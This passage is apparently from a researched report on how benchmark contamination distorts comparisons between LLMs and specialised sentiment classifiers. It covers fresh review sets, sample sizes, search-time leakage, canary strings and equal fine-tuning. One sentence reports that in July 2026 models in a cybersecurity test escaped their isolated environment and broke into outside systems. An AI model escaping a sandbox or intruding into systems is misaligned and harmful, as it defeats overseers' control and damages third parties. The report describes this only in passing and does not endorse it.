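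Rewriting a review has its own risks. The new version describes the same film and opinion, so a model may still connect it with the label it memorised. The LLM that rewrites the review might remove sarcasm or soften a complaint so much that the label no longer fits. It also replaces the reviewer's prose with its own, which could put a specialised model trained on human reviews at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to contamination.

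### A recipe for new reviews

For a comparison on product reviews, post-cutoff collection is usually the most practical option. A researcher could proceed as follows:

1. **Set the date.** List the training cut-off of every model, including any data used for later tuning, and take the latest. With Llama 2, whose tuning data ran to July 2023, the reviews would have to start in August 2023.
2. **Collect reviews posted after that date.** Go by the date on each review, since a dataset released recently may contain old reviews.
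3. **Remove copies of older text.** Search for long runs of words that also appear in earlier reviews, because people and sellers reuse text.
4. **Screen for machine-written reviews.**
5. **Match the old test set** on product type, length and star rating.
6. **Label by the same rule** as the old test set, which for Amazon polarity means leaving out three-star reviews.
7. **Turn off web access** and any other tools while the models label the reviews.
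8. **Keep the set private** until the comparison is over.

If a developer doesn't publish a cut-off, the release date of the exact model version is a safe substitute. The first step should also cover any model used to train another. Jacovi and colleagues treat a model trained on another model's output as sharing that model's contamination. If Llama 2 labelled the training data for a specialised model, Llama 2's cut-off counts too.

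Machine-written reviews are a concern in a new test set because the old benchmarks contain practically none. An LLM may be better at classifying text like its own, and the star rating on a fake review may not reflect anyone's opinion. No screening method is fully reliable, so the researcher should report the results with and without the flagged reviews.

Matching the old and new reviews makes it possible to compare scores on them. If the new reviews were shorter or more mixed, both models might do worse on them without any contamination. The way researchers write the questions can also matter. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues found that LLM-written questions and fill-in-the-blank questions from the same material gave very different patterns of decline after the cut-off. A good precaution is to collect a second sample from before the cut-off with the same program and filters. *AntiLeakBench*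 (2024), which builds questions from recently updated facts, includes samples from before and after the cut-off for this purpose.

A shop that only wants to predict a model's accuracy on its own reviews doesn't need to match its test set to the public benchmark. A random sample of its customers' reviews would work better, including three-star reviews if the shop needs to classify those too.

Jacovi and colleagues advise against any benchmark whose answers appear beside the texts on the web, such as Amazon and IMDB reviews. New reviews avoid the problem only for a while, because the next web crawl may collect them with their star ratings. The researcher should therefore test all the models within a short period and not reuse the set for later models. She should also use a service whose terms exclude test data from training, and hold some reviews back in case she needs a second test.

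### How many reviews are enough?

When two models label the same reviews, the reviews that both get right or both get wrong say nothing about which is better. A paired test, such as McNemar's test, uses only the reviews on which exactly one model is right. Suppose that an LLM would get 94% of new reviews right and a specialised model 95%, and that they break down like this:

| | Specialised model right | Specialised model wrong |
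|---|---|---|
| **LLM right** | 91.5% | 2.5% |
| **LLM wrong** | 3.5% | 2.5% |

The models differ in correctness on d = 6% of the reviews, and the difference in accuracy is δ = 1 point. The number of reviews needed is approximately

n = (1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − δ²))² ÷ δ²

where 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With d = 0.06 and δ = 0.01, this gives about 4,700 reviews. In a sample of that size, the models would differ in correctness on about 282 reviews, and the specialised model would be ahead by about 47. The standard error of that lead is √282, or about 17 reviews.

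| Share of reviews on which only one model is right | To detect 0.5 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9,400 | 2,400 | 590 |
| 6% | 18,800 | 4,700 | 1,200 |
| 10% | 31,400 | 7,800 | 2,000 |

If each model labelled a different set of reviews, detecting the same one-point difference would take about 8,200 reviews per model. With only 200 reviews, as in Krugmann and Hartmann's headphone test, a paired test could reliably detect a difference of about five points, assuming the same 6% share. A small pilot can estimate the actual share.

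Measuring inflation takes more data because it means comparing the gap between the models on old reviews with the gap on new ones. Detecting a one-point change in the gap would take about 9,400 old reviews and 9,400 new ones. All these figures assume that the reviews are independent. Many reviews of the same product count for less than the same number of reviews of different products, so it makes sense to limit the number per product, as the IMDB dataset does for films.

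### Looking up the answers

Even reviews written yesterday can be contaminated if the LLM can search the web. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested three search-based models from the company Perplexity on public benchmarks. For about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, the models found copies of the benchmark with the answers on Hugging Face. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions across the benchmarks fell by about 15%. This would change a total score by well under one point, which is enough to matter when two models have similar scores.

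Older benchmarks can be much worse. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical questions. For MedMCQA, the agent found the answer on the web for almost a quarter of the questions, and its accuracy on most of these was 97.5%. Its accuracy was 84.4% on questions where its search results pointed to benchmark sites but it opened no page containing the question or its answer. Part of that gap may exist because widely copied questions are easier. Overall, the researchers estimate that such leaks raised scores by up to 4%.

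Neither study included reviews, but reviews are especially easy to look up. A search for an unusual phrase may lead to the original page, with the star rating beside the text. A fine-tuned BERT model can't search, so web access would help only the LLM.

In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that using search engines' date filters to limit results to older pages is insufficient for tests that rely on a model not seeing later information. They recommended saved snapshots of the web instead. Researchers can switch off web access for sentiment analysis, which doesn't need it.

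The makers of a dataset can't rule out this kind of contamination in advance because it depends on how somebody runs the test. Angulo and colleagues therefore want researchers to record it with each score. They also describe how, in July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into outside systems, though the developer had deliberately relaxed the safeguards. A model that can only return a label for a review couldn't do anything similar.

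### Publishing a test set without feeding it to crawlers

Other researchers will want to check the result, which eventually means publishing the reviews. Jacovi and colleagues suggest publishing them in an encrypted file, such as a password-protected zip archive, with the key beside it. Anyone can then open the file, but web crawlers normally won't. Compression without a password is not enough, since some crawlers unpack archives. Jacovi and colleagues also suggest a licence that forbids redistributing altered copies, including unencrypted ones.

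A canary string is a long, unique code that the makers of a benchmark put in every file. According to *BetterBench* (2024), a guide to benchmark quality, developers can search their training data for the code and remove the files that contain it, and the makers can check whether a model has learned the code. Removing the files relies on developers' cooperation, and neither method works on copies that have lost the code. A model that can recite the code has probably trained on a file from the benchmark, but not necessarily on the test items.

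Encryption and canary strings protect the researcher's file, but they do nothing about the original reviews, which remain on the shop's website.

While the set is still secret, the researcher can publish a hash, a short code computed from the file. Any change to the file would change the hash, so others can later confirm that she didn't swap reviews after seeing the results. *MedPhysBench* uses both hashes and a canary string.

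*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing test questions in a form that models can answer but can't learn from. A Transformer, the design behind most LLMs, converts each token of a prompt into lists of numbers called keys and values. Once it has stored these, it can write an answer without the original text, but normal training needs the text. The published test set would therefore contain the stored numbers, one further set of numbers for the last token, and the correct answer, but not the text of the question.

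Each model has its own keys and values, so the plan also requires a way to translate them between models. In the short term, a benchmark's makers would encode it with one widely used "anchor" model, and other developers would convert the resulting keys and values for their own models. In the longer term, all models might share a common format based on how similar each text is to a fixed set of examples. The paper argues from earlier work that such translation is possible, but does not test a complete system.

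The proposal has several weaknesses:

- Attackers can sometimes reconstruct a text from its keys and values, though this is harder with newer model designs.
- A developer who wanted to cheat could probably use the stored numbers as a fixed input and train a model to produce the published answer.
- The files are large. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, 100,000 tokens take up 50 gigabytes, or about 350 megabytes after heavy compression. A set of 4,700 reviews averaging 150 tokens would need about 350 gigabytes, or 2.5 compressed.

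The proposal is also poorly suited to comparing LLMs with specialised models. BERT reads a whole text at once and does not generate an answer from stored keys and values, so a BERT classifier could not use the published data as proposed. Translation errors could easily be larger than a one-point difference between two models.

### Do private benchmarks help at all?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) seems to give a reason to doubt that keeping test data private is worthwhile. The researchers studied 60 language benchmarks to find out why some become saturated, meaning that they can no longer separate the best models. Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, and the researchers conclude that hiding the test data does not prevent saturation.

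They measure saturation from the scores of the five best models:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of that difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the five scores lie within the margin of error. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers call high.

This index doesn't measure contamination. The top scores can be close together because all five models are good, because all have memorised the test, or because all are stuck at the same level. LiveBench, which is updated regularly to limit contamination, had an index of 0.99 with top scores of only about 79%. A contaminated benchmark could have a low index if only one of the five models had seen it. The result is therefore compatible with private data preventing all inflation or none of it.

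The comparison also includes only four private benchmarks. If secrecy made no difference, there would still be about a 6% chance that none of the four was among the 29 with high saturation. Even that result would not have been significant at the usual 5% level in a test that only counted whether each benchmark was highly saturated.

The index also deliberately understates the precision of large tests. To keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if a test with n items had only √n, so a test of 4,700 reviews would count as having about 69. If its top five models ranged from 94% to 95%, the index would be about 0.94, or "very high" saturation, although a paired test would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference under the assumptions above. The index is meant for comparing benchmarks, not for testing whether one model beats another.

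The study gives reasons to use large test sets and to replace them. A benchmark's age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Older and smaller benchmarks were more saturated, though the trend with age was not statistically significant on its own. The researchers suggest that developers gradually adapt their models to any fixed test, even without a leak. A private set of reviews might be saturated from the start, because good classifiers already get about 95% of reviews right. Such a set could still help a shop choose the cheapest of several equally accurate models.

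## How can the two kinds of model be compared on equal terms?

Testing on new reviews ensures that neither model was trained on the answers, but one may still have been trained on far more examples of the task. A specialised model may have been trained on 25,000 labelled reviews. An LLM may have been trained on as many during instruction tuning, or on none, and outsiders often can't find out which. This difference in training can account for part of the gap in their scores. Whether that makes the comparison unfair depends on the question it is meant to answer.

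### Two questions, two tests

A shop that wants to start sorting its reviews next month needs to know which model works better off the shelf. The training each developer gave its model is part of what the shop gets. Comparing a zero-shot LLM with a fine-tuned specialised model is therefore fair for this purpose, provided that the reviews are new and the shop could use both models as tested. A shop with no labelled reviews should compare the LLM with a ready-made classifier such as SiEBERT. A shop with 500 labelled reviews could use them to fine-tune a specialised model and include some in the LLM's prompt.

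A researcher may instead want to know which approach learns the task better from the same examples. Comparing a zero-shot LLM with a fine-tuned model can't answer that, because the fine-tuned model may win thanks to its labels, and the LLM may win thanks to labelled reviews hidden in its training data. Contamination aside, the near-tie that Csanády and colleagues found on IMDB between zero-shot GPT-4 and a fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large is useful to somebody choosing between the two as they stand, but it doesn't show how much GPT-4 would have learned from the same labelled reviews.

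Once a researcher fine-tunes the LLM, it becomes a specialised model too. The second question is therefore which pretrained model makes the better starting point.

### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about an evaluation task during training. This covers more than task contamination. For example, a developer who picks pretraining data because they raise benchmark scores is training on the test task, even if the data contain no labelled examples of it. The researchers consider the practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and propose to correct for it by fine-tuning every model on the same task data before testing.

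They tried this on 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, using MMLU and GSM8K. To compare models from before and after November 2023, they fitted

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

where C is the computation used in pretraining, r is the score from guessing, c is the point at which models start to beat guessing, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The lead of newer models at equal computation is θ. For the correction, every model made three passes over about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks (for MMLU) or 600,000 mathematics problems (for GSM8K).

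| Gap in accuracy | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, as released | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| The same models after equal fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without added practice | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same models after further equal fine-tuning | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The last two rows are a check on the method. The researchers deliberately gave some older models an advantage and then removed it by fine-tuning all of them equally. None of the remaining gaps was statistically significant.

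Newer models might instead have memorised the test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. Newer models had no significant lead when scored by the probabilities they assigned to the written answers, but they led by 11 to 12 points when the same questions had lettered options, as in MMLU. Memorising the questions should have helped in both formats, so the likelier explanation is that newer models were better at multiple choice. Answer format can also affect zero-shot sentiment scores, as it did for the original GPT-3 on SST-2.

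In a larger study, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks, including SST-2. They tested each model as released and after fine-tuning on each benchmark's own training data. They used at most 50,000 training examples per benchmark, tried three learning rates for each model, and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models.

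They then checked whether different benchmarks ranked the models in the same order, using Kendall's τ:

τ = share of model pairs in the same order − share in the opposite order

The average τ between two benchmarks was 0.52 for the released models and 0.76 after fine-tuning. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks ranked an average of 76% of model pairs in the same order before fine-tuning and 88% after. Some models moved many places, such as the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5, which rose in one question-answering ranking from 50th, just below a 335-million-parameter version of GPT-2, to 14th.

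For SST-2, the study also compared the ranking with one based on how well each model predicted text from 2025, which was newer than all the models. Averaged over three kinds of text, the agreement between the rankings (τ) rose from 0.35 to 0.63. Much of the original SST-2 ranking apparently reflected how well prepared the models were for the task.

Zhang and colleagues say that fine-tuned scores measure a model's potential, and that testing models as released is still the way to find out how they would perform without adaptation. Testing after fine-tuning fits the researcher's question, and testing models as released fits the shop's.

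*Leaderboard Incentives* gives a theoretical argument for the same procedure. It treats model developers as players in a game and proves that, under current benchmarks, the game has no Nash equilibrium (a state in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy). With equal tuning before the test, and under mild conditions, the game has exactly one equilibrium, which ranks the models by their underlying quality.

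### What equal fine-tuning leaves out

Fine-tuning two models equally doesn't necessarily make either forget test labels it has seen, as Magar and Schwartz's experiments with BERT showed. A researcher who wants to remove the advantages of both extra fine-tuning and prior exposure to the labels therefore has to fine-tune the models equally and test them on new reviews.

Many providers of commercial LLMs do not easily allow fine-tuning, and Zhang and colleagues fairly blame them for this. A researcher who still has to evaluate a closed model can put the same labelled reviews in the prompt, though a prompt holds far fewer than a training set.

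The choice of training data can also change the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model on four different sets of 1,000 examples, and its accuracy on the same test varied by more than 16 points. Their alternative needs only one labelled example. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training reinforces those that earn a reward:

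1. The model practises on the labelled example until it has learned the form of the task.
2. It answers each unlabelled test question several times, and an answer earns a reward if it matches the majority of the model's own answers.

Before this procedure, fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored an average of 27 points higher than the original on mathematics problems. After all the models went through it, the gap almost disappeared, although models trained on the output of a stronger model kept an advantage. The choice of the labelled example changed the score by less than one point.

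Wang and Heckel did not try the method on sentiment, where majority voting could reinforce a model's usual mistakes, such as classifying sarcastic praise as positive. A fine-tuned BERT classifier also gives the same answer every time, so the second step would not work for it as it stands. For reviews, ordinary fine-tuning is probably the better choice, because labelled reviews are plentiful.

### Letting the specialised model read more reviews

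Besides labelled examples, an LLM's training data probably includes a vast number of reviews as plain text. A researcher can give a specialised model some of the same exposure by continuing its pretraining on unlabelled reviews before fine-tuning. Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues did this with the smaller version of RoBERTa in *Don't Stop Pretraining* (2020). The table gives F1 scores, which are close to accuracy on a balanced dataset like IMDB.

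| Extra reading before fine-tuning | IMDB sentiment | Helpfulness of Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0 | 65.1 |
| Biomedical papers | 94.1 | 65.1 |
| 24.75 million Amazon reviews | 95.4 | 66.5 |
| The training reviews of the task itself | 95.5 | 68.5 |
| Amazon reviews, then the task's own | 95.6 | 68.7 |

Each figure is an average over five training runs. Extra training on reviews helped, but extra training on biomedical papers did not, so the gain came from the kind of text rather than the extra training itself. On IMDB the gain was at most 0.6 points. This is small, but about four times the difference between GPT-4 and RoBERTa-Large in Csanády and colleagues' comparison, so it could change which model scores higher when results are close. With only 50 or 100 labelled examples, as in Dubey's experiments, training on extra text adds several points.

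Pretraining on only the task's own texts works well and takes the least compute. In a test on medical abstracts, it was nearly 60 times faster than pretraining on a whole field's texts. But Gururangan and colleagues also found that a model adapted to one dataset's texts did worse on a second dataset from the same field than a model adapted to that second dataset. Pretraining on IMDB reviews may therefore help mainly with IMDB. Dubey similarly points out that even if pretraining on the test texts helps no more than pretraining on similar texts would, a model pretrained on the benchmark's texts can beat one that was not, without being better at real tasks.

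For a fair test, the specialised model should be trained on reviews like those the shop receives, and none from the test set. A researcher who trains on a large Amazon collection and tests on Amazon polarity would have to remove the test reviews from the collection first, since the two datasets may overlap. Even then, the models' exposure to reviews is only roughly equal, because nobody outside the company that built a closed LLM knows how many reviews it was trained on or how many included star ratings.

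### Models trained only on text up to a fixed date

Economists who test whether a model could have predicted share prices have a similar problem, because training data taken from today's web includes what happened to those prices. Some of them now train models only on text from before a chosen date. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built a BERT-type series, ChronoBERT, and a GPT-type series, ChronoGPT, each with a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. They trained the 1999 versions on 7 billion tokens of text written before 2000, and made each later version by training the previous one on a further year of text.

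The 1999 versions cannot have trained on the SST-2 dataset, which did not yet exist. The 2024 versions could have, since their training data included web crawls from 2013 onwards. After fine-tuning on SST-2, the models scored:

| Model | Text up to 1999 | Text up to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| ChronoBERT (149 million parameters) | 91.8% | 92.6% |
| ChronoGPT (124 million parameters) | 89.7% | 88.5% |

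Twenty-five more years of text raised one score and lowered the other, each by about a point. SST-2's evaluation sets contain fewer than 2,000 snippets, so both changes could be due to chance. The later scores show no sign of inflation from exposure, but these models may have had little exposure. ChronoBERT's training data was filtered by He and colleagues to keep text that a classifier rated as educational, and casual film reviews would seldom pass.

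Their test for leaks is also fairly weak. They asked each version of ChronoBERT to fill in the name of the president inaugurated after a given election, and none correctly named a new president elected after its cut-off. But the 1999 version answered "Roosevelt" for the 1992 election, which Bill Clinton won. A model that gets this wrong after seven years of news coverage could also fail to name later presidents even if later text had leaked into its training data.

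A zero-shot comparison needs date-limited models that follow instructions. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) introduces some, including one with no training text later than 1999, and suggests estimating the effect of later knowledge by comparing them with unrestricted models of similar size, such as a 3-billion-parameter Llama. But the Llama model also had different and probably much more training text, which could explain part of any difference in performance. Comparing two versions from the same dated series would better isolate the effect of later knowledge. *DatedGPT* (2026) makes this possible from 2013 to 2024 with twelve separately trained models of 1.3 billion parameters, whose instruction data have the same date limits.

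Pretraining each DatedGPT model took about 2,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, which is little compute by industry standards but a lot for a study of sentiment analysis. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) notes that each new cut-off requires careful selection of texts and further training. All these models are also far smaller than commercial LLMs, so although they can help to show how much exposure adds to a score, they can't show whether a leading LLM beats RoBERTa on reviews.

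### Searching the data and splitting the results

If both models' training data are public, a researcher can search them for the test reviews and report accuracy separately for reviews that each model has and has not seen. The specialised model then serves as a check on difficulty. Suppose that a search finds 1,000 of 10,000 test reviews in the LLM's data and none in the specialised model's:

| Reviews | LLM | Specialised model |
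|---|---|---|
| In the LLM's training data | 97% | 96% |
| Not in it | 94% | 95% |

The LLM scores three points higher on the reviews in its training data than on the rest. The specialised model was trained on none of these reviews but also scores one point higher on them, so they are probably easier. That leaves about two points of inflation on a tenth of the test, or 0.2 points overall. The estimate is too low if the search missed paraphrased copies.

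Developers of open models increasingly run such searches themselves. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) reports that the developers of Tulu 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, excluded any training dataset that overlapped with more than 2% of their evaluation suite. Their public software can match whole texts, runs of tokens or embeddings. On IMDB, a 2% limit would allow a dataset containing up to 500 test reviews. By the formula for remembered labels, a model with 95% accuracy would gain at most 0.1 percentage points from those reviews, although the gains from several such datasets could add up.

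*From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* also distinguishes leaked test items from related tasks, and its audit checks about 6 million examples from 309 tasks for leaked items. A comparison of the two kinds of model should report on both, because an LLM's training data may include a thousand labelled Yelp reviews even if they include no IMDB test reviews.

Counting the examples of a task in a model's training data doesn't show how much they helped, though. Li and Flanigan found 33 examples of RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, in the tuning data of Vicuna, a chat model based on LLaMA. Vicuna scored 10.6 points higher than LLaMA on the task. But Alpaca, whose tuning data contained no examples of RTE, also improved on LLaMA's score, by 3.1 points, presumably because general instruction tuning had made it better at answering.

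### A crossed design

To separate memory of the test reviews from practice at the task, a researcher can vary both in one study. She tests the models on old and new reviews, first as released and then after equal fine-tuning:

1. Choose an open LLM and a ready-made sentiment classifier, so that she can fine-tune both.
2. Draw 9,400 reviews from the Amazon polarity test split, and collect as many from after both models' cut-offs, matched on product type, length and stars. That is about enough to detect a one-point change in the gap.
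3. Set aside 10,000 other labelled reviews for training, half from each period, so that the training doesn't favour either test set.
4. Test both models as released.
5. Fine-tune both on the 10,000 reviews, trying the same number of settings for each and choosing by accuracy on separate validation reviews.
6. Test both again, and repeat the last two steps with other samples of training reviews.

The result can depend on which training reviews the researcher happens to draw. This variation is largest for small training sets, so Dubey recommends using several independent training samples for them.

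These invented results show how to read such a study:

| Condition | Reviews | LLM | Specialised model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | Old | 96.0% | 95.0% | +1.0 |
| As released | New | 94.0% | 94.5% | −0.5 |
| Equal fine-tuning | Old | 97.2% | 95.2% | +2.0 |
| Equal fine-tuning | New | 95.2% | 94.7% | +0.5 |

A typical published comparison would include only the top row, where the LLM leads by a point. On new reviews the specialised model leads by half a point, so it is the better choice for a shop that wants to use a model without further training. After equal training the LLM leads on new reviews, so it is the better starting point for a shop with 10,000 labelled reviews.

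The gap between the two models is 1.5 points smaller on new reviews than on old ones, both before and after training. The LLM has therefore probably memorised some of the old test reviews. Training shifts the gap one point in the LLM's favour, which suggests that the specialised model had already had more training on the task.

Other patterns would point to other explanations:

| As released: old, new | Equal fine-tuning: old, new | Most likely explanation |
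|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | +1, +1 | The LLM is better, and neither memory nor practice explains its lead |
| +1, −1 | +1, −1 | The LLM remembers old test reviews, and the specialised model is better on new ones |
| −2, −2 | 0, 0 | The specialised model had more practice, and the two do equally well after the same training |
| +1, −1 | −1, −1 | The LLM knew the style of the old reviews, and training taught it to the specialised model too |
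| −1, −1 | +1, −1 | Training helped the LLM only on old reviews, so some of the training reviews may be in the old test set |

The fourth pattern could also mean that training overwrote the LLM's memory of the old reviews. In the last pattern, both models would have trained on the leaked reviews, but larger models tend to gain more from such leaks.

A change in results between old and new reviews can also have a cause other than contamination, such as products or slang that one of the models handles better. A date-limited model is a useful control. The 1999 version of ChronoBERT can't have been pretrained on any Amazon review posted after that year, so after fine-tuning, any large difference between its scores on the old and new test sets would mean that the sets differ in difficulty. Bordt and colleagues used a different safeguard for tables of data. One of their novel tables, the 2022 income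 survey, comes from other researchers, who built it to resemble the well-known Adult table.

With a closed LLM, the researcher can usually carry out only the first half of the plan, which is enough to answer the shop's question but not the researcher's.

### Can rankings be trusted when scores cannot?

Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote both studies of equal fine-tuning, is more hopeful about old benchmarks. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (also the title of his 2025 book), he argues that a model's accuracy on one dataset is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, even a similar one, but that the ranking of models usually carries over. The best evidence comes from image recognition, where models that did well on ImageNet, the field's main benchmark, also did well on other datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot,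 a dataset designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. When they trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

If this held for sentiment analysis, contamination would matter less, because every model's IMDB score could be a few points too high and the best model would still rank first. But the image models had all trained on the same examples, so none had a head start. The essay warns that unequal preparation threatens the rankings of LLMs, and recommends equal fine-tuning as the remedy. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt calls benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable.

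It is less clear that the remedy works for comparing an LLM with a BERT-type model. All 61 models in the study by Zhang and colleagues were LLMs that read text from left to right. After fine-tuning, a single factor explained 86% of the variation in their scores, and that factor rose with pretraining compute. The rankings may have agreed so well because the models differed mainly in scale. BERT also differs from an LLM in design, since it reads the words on both sides of a word at once.

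The GLUE results of He and colleagues offer a small test, because they fine-tuned both kinds of model on each of the benchmark's eight tasks. ChronoBERT beat ChronoGPT on all eight, in both the 1999 and the 2024 versions. He and colleagues attribute this to the difference in design, but the 1999 ChronoBERT had also processed 460 billion tokens in training, compared with only 21 billion for the 1999 ChronoGPT. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 beat BERT on six tasks, including SST-2 (95.5% to 92.6%), but BERT did better on judging grammar and recognising paraphrases.

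Without equal fine-tuning, comparisons on even two sets of Amazon reviews can give conflicting results, as they did for SiEBERT and GPT-4 on electronics and headphone reviews. Old benchmarks can probably still distinguish good classifiers from poor ones, whatever their design. They are much less reliable for ranking an LLM and a specialised model whose scores are within a few points of each other, as the best models' scores usually are on sentiment.

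A ranking also doesn't show the size of the lead, which a shop needs to know if the more accurate model costs more to run. The shop might pay extra for a lead of three points but not for one of 0.3. By Hardt's argument, it can't learn the size of the lead from an old benchmark, so it would have to test both models on its own reviews.
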